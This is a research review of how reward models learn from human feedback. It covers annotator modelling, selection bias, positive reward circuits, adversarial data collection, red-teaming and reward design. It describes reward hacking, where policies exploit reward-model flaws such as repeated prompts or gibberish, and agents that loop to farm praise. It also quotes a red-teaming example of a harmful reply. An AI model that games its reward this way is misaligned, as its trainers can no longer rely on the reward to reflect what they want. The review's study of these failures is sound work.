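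The premise held here. The literal learner was more accurate with people who were trying to teach than with people who weren't, and the learner that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. But the top of the ranking wasn't as predicted. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal learner did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

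One reason is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The teaching model fit better than the ordinary model for only 70% of the people given that instruction. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the learner based on the teaching model fell by ten points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result, because the first learner would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

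A more realistic model of the teachers didn't fix this. A blend of the two models predicted people's movements much better than either alone, but a learner that used it was no better at identifying the reward. Milli and Dragan show with a nine-observation example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring what people want. The better predictor in their example matches the observed behaviour exactly. It is worse at inferring goals because the learner also assumes that two goals are equally common when one is twice as common as the other, and the worse predictor's error happens to offset this mistake. Correcting one of a learner's assumptions can therefore make its inferences worse if another assumption is still wrong.

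Some evidence suggests that a learner can do well by estimating how much an annotator plans ahead, instead of assuming it. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019) studied a system that searches for a target word by asking whether other words are relevant to it. A teacher who plans ahead may say yes to a word that isn't very relevant because the answer will steer the next question closer to the target. In simulations, they paired literal and planning teachers with learners designed for each type, and the four pairings ranked in the order that Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts. They then built a learner that estimated from the answers how much the person was planning. It performed about as well with each type of teacher as a learner designed for that type. Ten students and researchers also found target words more efficiently with this learner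 than with a literal one, and the difference became significant after 12 questions.

Ten people doing one simple task is too little evidence to be conclusive, but the two sets of results are compatible. Assuming that everyone is teaching is risky, and reading everyone literally is a safer default. A learner that considers both possibilities may do better still if it gets enough answers from each person to tell whether that person is teaching.

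### Options the annotator never considered

In a fixed comparison, the data include exactly what the annotator turned down. When annotators write their own examples or correct an answer however they like, the data include only what they did, so the learner has to rely on an assumption about what else they considered.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the problem with a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap and plain but contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

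Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to care about value or looks, and expects each type to pick the matching pack 90% of the time. If the shopper saw both packs and bought the flashy one, the probability that they care about value should fall from 50% to 10%. If they saw only the flashy pack, either type would have bought it, so the probability should stay at 50%. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper saw both packs will still lower it to 10%, even though the purchase contained no information about their preferences.

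Mistakes of this kind don't always do much harm. Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids that contained lava, and gave the learner a wrong set of available routes. Usually the mistake was too small to change the learner's later behavior. They also prove that the errors can cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either the real set or the assumed one. Swapping the two sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, which is possible because a wrong assumption sometimes makes the learner more confident in the truth. If both versions are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. The errors don't cancel when they all run in one direction, as they would if annotators all overlooked the same options.

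The serious failures occurred when the best route was missing from the person's actual options, and those options and the ones the learner assumed each included routes the other lacked. Losses were then about ten times larger than the worst losses in the two most similar types of error. In the extreme case, the route the person chooses is, by their real preferences, the worst of the options the learner assumes they had, so the learner infers the opposite preferences.

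A fairly natural misunderstanding can cause a failure like this. In one grid, the best demonstration avoided the lava and didn't end at the goal. The simulated person assumed that a route had to end at a "goal", so they considered only those routes and gave a long demonstration that crossed lava. The robot treated the safer route as one they had considered and rejected, and so learned a badly mistaken reward.

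The parts of an answer that an annotator leaves unedited are ambiguous, partly because the annotator may never have considered changing them. An interface could reduce this ambiguity by recording which sources the annotator opened and which alternatives they saw.

### Cases that get no feedback

Annotators who choose their own cases also leave cases out, which can produce selection bias. How much the bias matters depends on why they chose those cases.

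Suppose an annotator likes programming and rates half of a chatbot's coding answers but only one in twenty of its poems. The sample is lopsided, but the ratings within each category are representative. If 60% of the poems are good, about 60% of the rated poems will be good too. A reward model flexible enough to treat code and poems separately will get both right on average, with less certainty about poems. Choosing cases by content that is also in the model's input is mostly harmless if the model is flexible and every kind of case gets some feedback.

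Choosing cases by how they turned out is much riskier. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 cautious answers, of which 80% are right, and 1,000 confident ones, of which 60% are right. Users react to one in ten right answers, whether cautious or confident. They react to half of the wrong cautious answers, because the caveats prompt them to check, but to only one in twenty wrong confident answers, because they rarely notice the mistake.

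| Answers | Truly right | Reactions to right answers | Reactions to wrong answers | Apparently right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 80 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 44% |
| Confident | 60% | 60 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 75% |

The confident answers now look much better than the cautious ones, even though every reaction was accurate. Collecting ten times as many reactions would give the same result.

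The ranking reverses because users notice one kind of mistake more than the other. If they reacted to half the wrong answers of both kinds, the last column would show 44% and 23%, which are far too low but in the right order. A reward model that converts scores to probabilities with a logistic curve, as Bradley–Terry does, would then shift every score by the same amount, which doesn't change which answer wins. A developer can therefore tolerate users who mostly report failures, as long as they don't report some kinds of failure and overlook others.

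Silence is even harder to interpret when people don't give ratings at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on actions such as copying an answer. They point out that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a conversational reply, even when they like it a lot. Suppose users like 60% of both, and copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the conversational replies they like. A learner that treats everything uncopied as disliked would put approval at 48% for factual answers and 3% for conversational replies, even though users like about 59% of the conversational replies they don't copy.

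Wang and colleagues sort responses by whether the user liked them and whether the user would react to them. Only responses that meet both conditions get copied. Their method trains one model to predict liking and another to predict reacting, then uses both to estimate the probability that the user liked each uncopied response. They tested it on three datasets of labelled responses, hiding most of the labels to imitate users who seldom react. On one dataset, R² (the share of variation in the true labels that the predictions explain) rose from 0.15 to 0.52, and on another from 0.55 to 0.79. Models trained with the corrected reward also gave safer answers.

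These gains come from simulated reactions, and the method assumes that a copy always means approval. A more basic problem is that the copying rate is only the product of how often users like something and how often they copy what they like. A rate of 48% could come from 60% liking and 80% copying, or from 80% liking and 60% copying. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it has already estimated the four groups correctly. To separate the two rates, a developer would need other evidence, such as direct ratings from a random sample of users.

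In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for users who misperceive results. They model a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from how each seems to turn out. Suppose the user recognises every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then appears to work 70% of the time. The user's choices look exactly like those of someone who perceives results correctly and whose option works 70% of the time, so the learner can't distinguish the two users however long it observes them.

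A system can sometimes tell an unbiased user from one with strong confirmation bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. The unbiased user will abandon the option, while the biased user will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test works when the bias depends on what the user already believes, but it can fail when the bias is fixed. It also requires giving people bad results on purpose, which a developer may be unwilling to do.

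### Praise that the learner adds up

Some systems let people reward an agent at any moment while it works. People training the simulated baking robot used such rewards partly to give instructions. Ordinary praise can also mislead an agent, because reinforcement learning normally optimises behaviour for total reward over time.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path into the house. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. Fido will learn the route if he takes a biscuit to mean "that was correct", but if he just wants biscuits, he should walk back and forth along the path and never go in.

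Suppose a step towards the house earns 1, a step back earns −0.5, and entering earns 5 and ends the session. Each step back and forward again then adds 0.5 to the total reward, before discounting. Whether Fido goes in depends on the discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward once for every step he has to wait. Just outside the door, pacing forever is worth (−0.5 + γ)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 that is about 2.1, so he goes in. At γ = 0.99 it is about 24.6, so he stays outside.

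People's feedback regularly creates such loops. Ho and colleagues showed 39 people a series of virtual dogs, each taking a single step on a small grid, and asked them to respond on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The researchers identified loops using people's own judgments of which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would enjoy, and found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one. The result was almost the same when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only spoken ones.

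Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. In data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, including some whose Tetris agents hardly ever cleared a line. Knox and Stone then modeled the rewards given by each of the 19 car trainers and trained new agents on each model. When future reward counted as much as immediate reward, the agents trained on all 19 models performed as badly as possible at the task, even though they collected more predicted reward than agents that considered only the next reward.

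The people in that test had trained agents that ignored the future, so they never saw the loops and couldn't respond to them. People do adjust somewhat. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, a dog improved steadily and then performed perfectly for seven days. People reduced their rewards for the intermediate steps but still gave an average of about 0.43 on a scale that went up to 1. By then, the one loop the researchers tested no longer clearly produced a net gain in reward.

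The premise behind Milli and Dragan's ranking fails in this case. Annotators who praise good steps are trying to teach, but if the learner adds up the praise, this can work worse than rewarding it only for reaching the goal.

One solution is for the agent to choose whichever action it expects to earn the most praise immediately. It then treats praise as a judgment of the action, but it can't plan a route through places where nobody has given feedback. Knox and Stone found that letting the task continue after the agent reaches the goal can also help, since the agent can still earn praise. This worked well in a simple grid, but problems returned when the agent updated its estimates mainly for places near its current position.

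A learner that treats praise purely as communication can still misread it, because people mean different things by praise. Ho and colleagues found two main groups. Fifteen people broadly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, while 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, apparently to show which areas were allowed. A learner that took every reward to mean "that was the right step" would misread the second group.

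An agent that gets a reward for each step that looks like progress on a long task may learn to create more steps. The danger is smaller for a chatbot that gets one score for a complete answer, because it can't collect extra reward by repeating steps.

### What annotators believe the model can do

Even a choice between two fixed examples can depend on how well the learner will perform after training, which neither example shows. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An annotator watches the car safely complete part of each route, but which route they should prefer depends on how well it will drive after training.

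Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −100 if it falls, while the long road is worth 5. An annotator who expects the car to fall 1% of the time values the cliff road at 8.9 and prefers it. One who expects a fall 10% of the time values it at −1 and prefers the long road. Both annotators assign the same values to the outcomes, but a learner that ignores their beliefs about the risk will infer that they have different rewards.

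Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the loss in a simplified setting where annotators make no random errors and the policy follows all their preferences. If an annotator misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 could lead to a loss of up to 10, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks.

They also trained simulated agents on a grid with a cliff, using artificial annotators who made different assumptions about how often the agent would move at random. When half of the agent's moves were random, annotators who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for those who assumed none were. When no moves were random, annotators who knew this produced 7.92, compared with 3.47 for those who assumed half were. But when 10% of moves were random, annotators who assumed none were did better than those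 who knew the true rate.

A study with real people suggests that beliefs affect judgments. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more careful one, both legal. People who had seen the crash chose the careful driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident in. The crash may have made people more concerned about safety in general, as well as lowering their opinion of the car.

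Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about the model's limitations or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. This supports letting annotators see the effect of their feedback, but the latest behaviour can also mislead them, because their choices should reflect how capable the model will be when training ends. An annotator who watches a clumsy early version may reject a risky manoeuvre that the finished model could perform safely, and the reward model will learn that people dislike the manoeuvre.

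## Do annotators who hunt for a model's errors produce better training data?

The workers in *Beat the Machine* found errors that a learner would never have selected for labeling, but finding them only helps if training on them improves a model. Researchers have tested this through adversarial data collection, in which annotators try to make a model fail. An annotator typically writes an input, sees the model's answer at once and earns a bonus if it is wrong. Because annotators choose the cases and can adapt to what they see, these trials are the closest thing to a direct experiment on annotators who explore.

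The best-controlled trials date from 2019 to 2021 and used classifiers and question-answering systems, not reward models. Most of their tasks had agreed correct answers, and nobody trained a policy against the resulting models.

### A randomised trial

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had online workers read the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, write five questions about each passage and highlight the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model trained to answer such questions, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. Everyone received the same base pay, and workers who fooled the model with all five questions doubled theirs. Of the 984 people who took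 part, 741 wrote questions.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the same passages, with about 11,300 questions in each set for the BERT comparison. They trained several models on each set and tested them on questions from other sources. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on three test sets that earlier researchers had collected adversarially. In the BERT comparison, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, gained the most. Its share of exactly right answers on one test set rose from 20.0% to 31.3%.

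On 12 other question-answering datasets, models usually did worse after training on adversarial data than after training on ordinary questions. BERT scored significantly lower on nine of the 12, by more than ten points on six of those. DROP was a clear exception. Adversarial data often helped on it, and its creators had also collected it adversarially.

The workers had apparently noticed what the model was good at and asked about it less. In held-out samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. More of the adversarial questions required reasoning about numbers, which BERT did badly. The workers were responding sensibly to how they were paid, but a model trained on their questions sees fewer questions about dates.

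### Trying to fool the model and keeping only the successes

Adversarial collection changes what people write, and it often also discards every example that the model got right. To separate these effects, Kaushik and colleagues built another training set of the same size by sampling at random from everything the adversarial workers had written, whether or not it had fooled the model. The table gives the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set.

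| Test set | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample of attempts to fool BERT | Trained on successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to beat RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |

Asking annotators to try to fool RoBERTa produced nearly all the improvement on the questions written to fool it. Keeping only the successful attempts added 0.6 points there but lowered RoBERTa's score on all 12 of the other datasets, and on most of them this drop was larger than the one from asking annotators to try. The number of "when" questions also fell, from 148 in the ordinary sample to 103 among all attempts and 50 among successful ones.

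If developers discard the attempts that failed to expose an error, they are selecting cases by outcome, which is the riskier kind of selection bias. Failed attempts can also help locate a flaw. Suppose an annotator suspects that a reward model overrates confident answers and finds five cases where it doesn't. Training data without those cases could teach the model to penalize confident answers in general. Developers should therefore probably keep everything that annotators write while hunting for errors.

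### When the annotator is the one who is wrong

An annotator can also appear to fool a model by making a mistake. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, annotators mark the wrong answer as correct on 5% of the questions they write, and the model never gives the same wrong answer as the annotator. Out of 1,000 questions, the 50 with a wrong answer key all count as successes for the annotators, as do the 190 of the other 950 that the model gets wrong. Wrong answer keys then account for 50 of the 240 successes, or 21%.

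If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, it gets only about 48 of those 950 questions wrong. The 50 wrong answer keys then account for just over half of the successes, although the annotators are no more careless than before. Without independent checks, the share of wrong answer keys in adversarial data rises as the model improves.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) found a decline of this kind in *Beat the AI*. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three increasingly strong models, keeping only questions the model answered incorrectly. Three other people then tried to answer each question in the test sets. At least one of them matched the writer's answer on 88% of the questions written against the weakest model and 83% of those written against the strongest. Some of the questions that no one matched were probably valid but too hard, so the drop doesn't measure annotator error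 exactly.

The adversarial training data was also less useful for ordinary questions. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 82.8 on a standard test (F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers). After training on the same number of adversarial questions, it scored 80.0, 75.1 or 72.1, with lower scores when the annotators had tried to beat a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the questions had become less like ordinary ones. Wrong answers in the training data may have contributed too, since the researchers removed unanswerable questions from the test sets but didn't screen the training questions one by one.

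Some of the errors annotators found were real but uninformative, because they depended on accidents of training. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data in a different random order, with different random starting values, it correctly answered about 19% of the test questions that had beaten the original model, which had answered none of them exactly right. A developer who retrains a reward model every few weeks could pay for many examples of flaws that would have disappeared anyway. Bartolo and colleagues suggest having annotators compete against several models at once, which should filter out errors peculiar to one of them.

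### Twenty rounds instead of one

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the hunt goes on for much longer. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, and they used only ten passages to make a long study affordable. Workers wrote statements in three versions of the task. One had no model to fool, one had a model that stayed the same throughout, and one had a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far. Each version ran for 20 rounds and collected 11,000 statements.

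The researchers and some colleagues also wrote a test set of about 1,000 statements on the same passages without using a model. Ordinary collection gave the best results for the first four rounds, then levelled off while the adversarial methods kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the regularly updated opponent was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary model was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on data from the fixed opponent scored in between. People scored 93.2%.

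The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer accidental clues to the right label. A classifier given only the statement, without the passage, correctly labelled 75% of the ordinary examples, compared with 70% of those written against the updated model. Such clues let a model score well without doing the task, much as a reward model can learn to favour length when accurate answers are usually longer.

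The two trials had opposite results for adversarial data, and several differences between them could explain this. One is the amount of data per passage. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage. In the trial by Wallace and colleagues, ordinary data still gave better results when workers had written 220 statements per passage, and the final training sets had around 700. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but Kaushik's single-round trial looks like an early stage of Wallace's longer one. A small set of hard, unusual examples may be difficult to learn from until other examples fill in the gaps between them.

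Updating the model also changes which examples earn workers a bonus. They can keep earning it with a trick that fools a fixed model, but they have to find a new trick once an updated model has learned from the old one. Workers fooled the fixed model about equally often throughout, but fooled the updated one less often over time. By the end, even the fixed model had led to better data than ordinary collection, so updating accounts for only part of the improvement.

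Wallace and colleagues also handled the data differently. At least three other workers labelled every statement without seeing the writer's label, and the writer earned the bonus only if the statement passed this check. The check removed 37% of the statements written against the updated model and 30% of the ordinary ones. The researchers trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones, which seems wise given the results of Kaushik and colleagues.

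Finally, the tests measured different things. The 26% improvement is for new statements about the same ten passages. On two other test sets, all three methods left the model about as accurate as it was before this training. So neither trial found that hunting for errors makes a model better in general. A bank training a chatbot to answer mortgage questions could plausibly cover its subject as thoroughly as Wallace and colleagues covered their passages, but a general-purpose assistant has far too many subjects for that.

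The adversarial examples each cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value because a few of them improved the model more than many ordinary ones did. When they trained a newer model on the same data, the advantage shrank from 26% fewer errors to about 16%.

### Adding to ordinary data instead of replacing it

Much of the harm in these experiments came from training on adversarial examples alone. When Bartolo and colleagues added their adversarial questions to the full set of 87,599 ordinary ones, RoBERTa scored 86.5 to 86.7 on the standard test, compared with 86.3 when trained on the ordinary questions alone. Its score on the questions written to beat RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to as much as 45.9. Kaushik and colleagues also found smaller losses when they mixed the two kinds of questions, but adding ordinary questions still worked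 better than adding adversarial ones on many of their datasets.

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) found in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* that training on adversarial messages made a classifier better at detecting such messages but worse at detecting ordinary offensive ones, even when other data was mixed in. Workers wrote offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each of three rounds. Another group wrote the same number of offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier, and the researchers trained a second classifier on those. Both classifiers also trained on more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. On the adversarial messages, the adversarially trained classifier had an F1 score for spotting offensive messages of 67.6, against 41.8 for the second classifier. On the ordinary messages,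 it scored 83.7 against 88.0. The workers trying to fool the classifier had largely avoided swearing, so the classifier trained on their messages had seen less of the plain abuse that most offensive people use.

A falling success rate is weak evidence that a classifier has no errors left, because how much freedom annotators have affects which errors they can find. The workers' success fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, but rose to 2.89 when Dinan and colleagues let workers reply to a conversation instead of writing a message from scratch. Workers could then use messages that are harmful only in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

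### Rare failures that matter a great deal

A loss of a few points on ordinary inputs may be acceptable if some failures are much worse than others. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, studied such a case with a classifier that was supposed to block any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors wrote continuations with injuries that the classifier would let through. Later they had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. The researchers also had a language model paraphrase earlier successful attacks. They replaced 11% of the original training data with the resulting examples, keeping the total the same.

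After adversarial training, the time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary stories didn't suffer. In a random sample of 100,033 passages, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries. A developer who relied on the random sample would have concluded that the adversarial training did nothing, because the failures it removed were too rare to show up there.

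The classifier still failed sometimes, and the doubled times may make it look better than it was. As it improved, the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a death that the text only hinted at. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they used other strategies and produced more blatant injuries. Paying for each success encourages borderline submissions, since they are easier to find than flagrant ones and earn the same amount. Annotators also disagree most about borderline cases, so a reward model might learn one contractor's view of where the line falls while keeping its worst flaws. Paying more for worse failures could help if someone other than the contractor rates how bad they are.

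### Red-teaming for a reward model

Reward models may benefit more than other classifiers from training on data from annotators who hunt for errors, because a policy can learn to exploit even a reward model's rare flaws, whereas a question-answering system mostly gets the questions people ordinarily ask.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes the closest case to human adversarial data collection for a reward model. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about topics of their choice and tried to get harmful replies. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. The main dataset contained 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 from conversations in which workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply.

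The researchers came to believe that this set-up had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They had let workers steer towards harm to fully exploit the model, which moved conversations in the two datasets in opposite directions. They recommended that anyone who wants a harmless model have users mostly choose the better reply. One plausible reason for the difficulty is that a conversation that always continues from the worse reply soon offers two bad options. The reward model can learn which is less bad, but the data contains few examples of good responses to harmful requests.

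The project had no comparison group that judged harmfulness without trying to cause it, so it wasn't a controlled test of hunting for errors. It also didn't test the method that worked best for Wallace and colleagues. Anthropic updated its models roughly every week for about five weeks, but the 22,000 comparisons it collected during that stage included no red-teaming.

Another Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), analysed 38,961 attacks by people. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while three other kinds of model showed no such trend. This is evidence that RLHF can make models more robust, but the paper compares training methods, not ways of collecting data.

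*Safe RLHF* (2023) avoids some of these problems by dividing the work. From the second round of training onwards, researchers attacked the current model to find new prompts. The model then answered the prompts, and crowdworkers judged the answers. Because the researchers didn't judge the answers, they couldn't turn their own mistakes into apparent failures of the model. The attack prompts were also mixed with others, including ordinary requests.

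### Machines that do the hunting

Recent work on reward models has mostly replaced the human hunters with automated ones. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to attack reward models by writing responses that one scores highly and another scores very low. Such a large disagreement usually means the response is bad and unlike anything in the training data. The attacks showed that one leading reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges, who didn't know which method had produced each response, confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the reward model.

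The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the ordinary preference data, each with a normal response as the winner and an attack as the loser. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under standard RLHF. The best policy was only slightly better in their synthetic tests, so the main benefit was delaying reward hacking. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another. Data from the human trials also suffered when it concentrated on a few weaknesses. A third round of attacks and retraining added little.

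In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that protection against one kind of attack often didn't extend to others. Training a reward model against small edits, such as typos and deleted words, did little to stop it from scoring a good answer higher when someone inserted an irrelevant sentence. A combination of methods worked best overall, reducing the success rate of small-edit attacks from 93% to 63%, but attacks that substituted plausible words still succeeded 97% of the time, given up to 512 rounds of edits.

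Even this partial protection improved the policies. An AI judge preferred answers from the policy trained on the more robust reward model in 46% of comparisons and answers from the policy trained on the ordinary one in 40%, with the rest tied. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, the split was 46% to 43%. Tamber and colleagues also trained a reward model more heavily against attacks, until it predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one, and it still produced a better policy. The losses on ordinary questions that Kaushik and colleagues measured might therefore matter less for a reward model, because a policy trained on it can learn to exploit its errors.

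Retraining the reward model against a changing policy can be unstable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes this instability as the main challenge for such methods, because the policy has to optimise a different reward each time.

People and machines also find different failures. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) compared questions from automated attackers with questions that paid human adversaries had written to provoke a chatbot. The automated questions were about as varied and effective, but the human adversaries relied more on provoking the chatbot directly. 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the automated ones.

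The method of Bukharin and colleagues finds errors only where two reward models disagree, so people could be especially useful for finding errors that both models make. If both overrate a legal answer that cites an invented ruling, the method will miss the error, but a lawyer might quickly think to test for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, proposed searching for cases where reward models and human annotators disagree but didn't implement the search, which Bukharin and colleagues think would be expensive and difficult. Nobody seems to have run a trial that randomly assigns experts to hunt for a reward model's errors or to judge ordinary pairs, has other experts check the labels, and then trains a policy on each set of data.

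## When people write the reward or the grading criteria themselves, does it match what they want?

People who look for a reward model's errors rely on a learner to draw the right conclusions from what they find, but people who write the reward themselves set the criteria directly. They then train a policy, watch what it does and revise the reward. In robotics, the reward is usually a formula with a few weights, while for language models it is more often a rubric that another model applies. In both cases, the policy optimises the reward as written, which often differs from what the person wanted.

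### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards. They counted these participants as experts because they had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students.

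The task was to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry on as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct reward gave 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other incentives, such as points for not being thirsty.

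Booth and colleagues checked whether the best policy under each submitted reward kept the agent fed as well as the best policy under the correct reward. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, 14 passed and the other 16 (53%) did not encode the task.

### Why a sensible ranking can fail

Suppose the food is six steps from the water. A designer gives the agent 1 point for each step on which it is fed and not thirsty, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 whenever it is thirsty. Each situation seems to have a reasonable score. But compare two ways the agent could spend its time:

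- It can stay at the water and keep drinking. It is then always hungry and never thirsty, and earns 0.8 per step.
- It can walk to the food, eat until it is thirsty and walk back. The six steps out earn 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Thirst takes ten steps to arrive on average, so eating earns about 10. The six steps back earn nothing. The total is 14.8 points in 22 steps, or 0.67 per step.

Over 200 steps, the agent that never eats collects 160 points and the one that eats collects about 135. The total for the agent that eats is too high, because it ignores the chance of getting thirsty on the way to the food. Accounting for thirst lowers that agent's reward to roughly 0.57 points per step.

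The same simplified sum shows why a reward can work in one layout and fail in another. If food and water are d steps apart and the agent earns s for being hungry but not thirsty, eating wins only when

(10 + ds) / (10 + 2d) > s, which simplifies to s < 10 / (10 + d).

On the smaller of the study's two grids, s has to be below 0.77 at the shortest distance, three steps, and below 0.53 at the longest, nine steps. A designer who chose 0.6 and tested it only in neighbouring corners would not notice that it is too high at nine steps.

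Lowering s doesn't always stop the agent from drinking indefinitely. One participant set the reward for being hungry but not thirsty at only 0.3 per step, but subtracted 1 point for each step spent hungry and thirsty. With food six steps away, the agent would lose 6 points walking back to the water, so a round trip would earn 5.8 points in 22 steps, or 0.26 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step. Booth and colleagues confirmed that the best policy under this reward was to drink indefinitely.

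Most participants (83%) talked about scoring each situation by how good it was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. People with no training in the subject made much the same mistake when they praised a virtual dog for each good step. Knowing about the problem didn't reliably prevent it. One participant remarked that a positive score for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet assigned that state a score of 0.5.

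The researchers had told all participants what the agent should achieve, so the errors came from translating that goal into a reward, and more freedom to set the numbers would not have prevented them. Professionals may make such errors less often than the participants did. Seven participants were undergraduates, and the ten best performers earned a bonus based on performance accumulated during training, which gave participants a reason to add incentives that might speed up learning.

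### What watching the agent can and can't fix

Designers who see a policy fail have to work out whether the reward was wrong or the algorithm hadn't learned yet. In a study by Booth and colleagues, participants tried about four rewards each. Of the 22 who tried several and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had fitted their reward to their own algorithm or settings, passing over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, one person's earlier reward kept an agent fed for 138,092 steps over the whole of training, compared with 1,031 for the reward that person submitted.

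A reward that suits only one algorithm can still be correctly specified if the right behaviour scores best under it. But a designer may discard a correct reward because an agent learned slowly from it, and replace it with one that trains the wrong behaviour faster.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found worse problems in published research. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate the relevant scores, seven gave a higher score to a car that drove well and crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still be acceptable. Some designers may have kept the crash penalty low on purpose, because a high penalty early in training can teach a car never to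 move. One of the nine rewards was also for a racing game.

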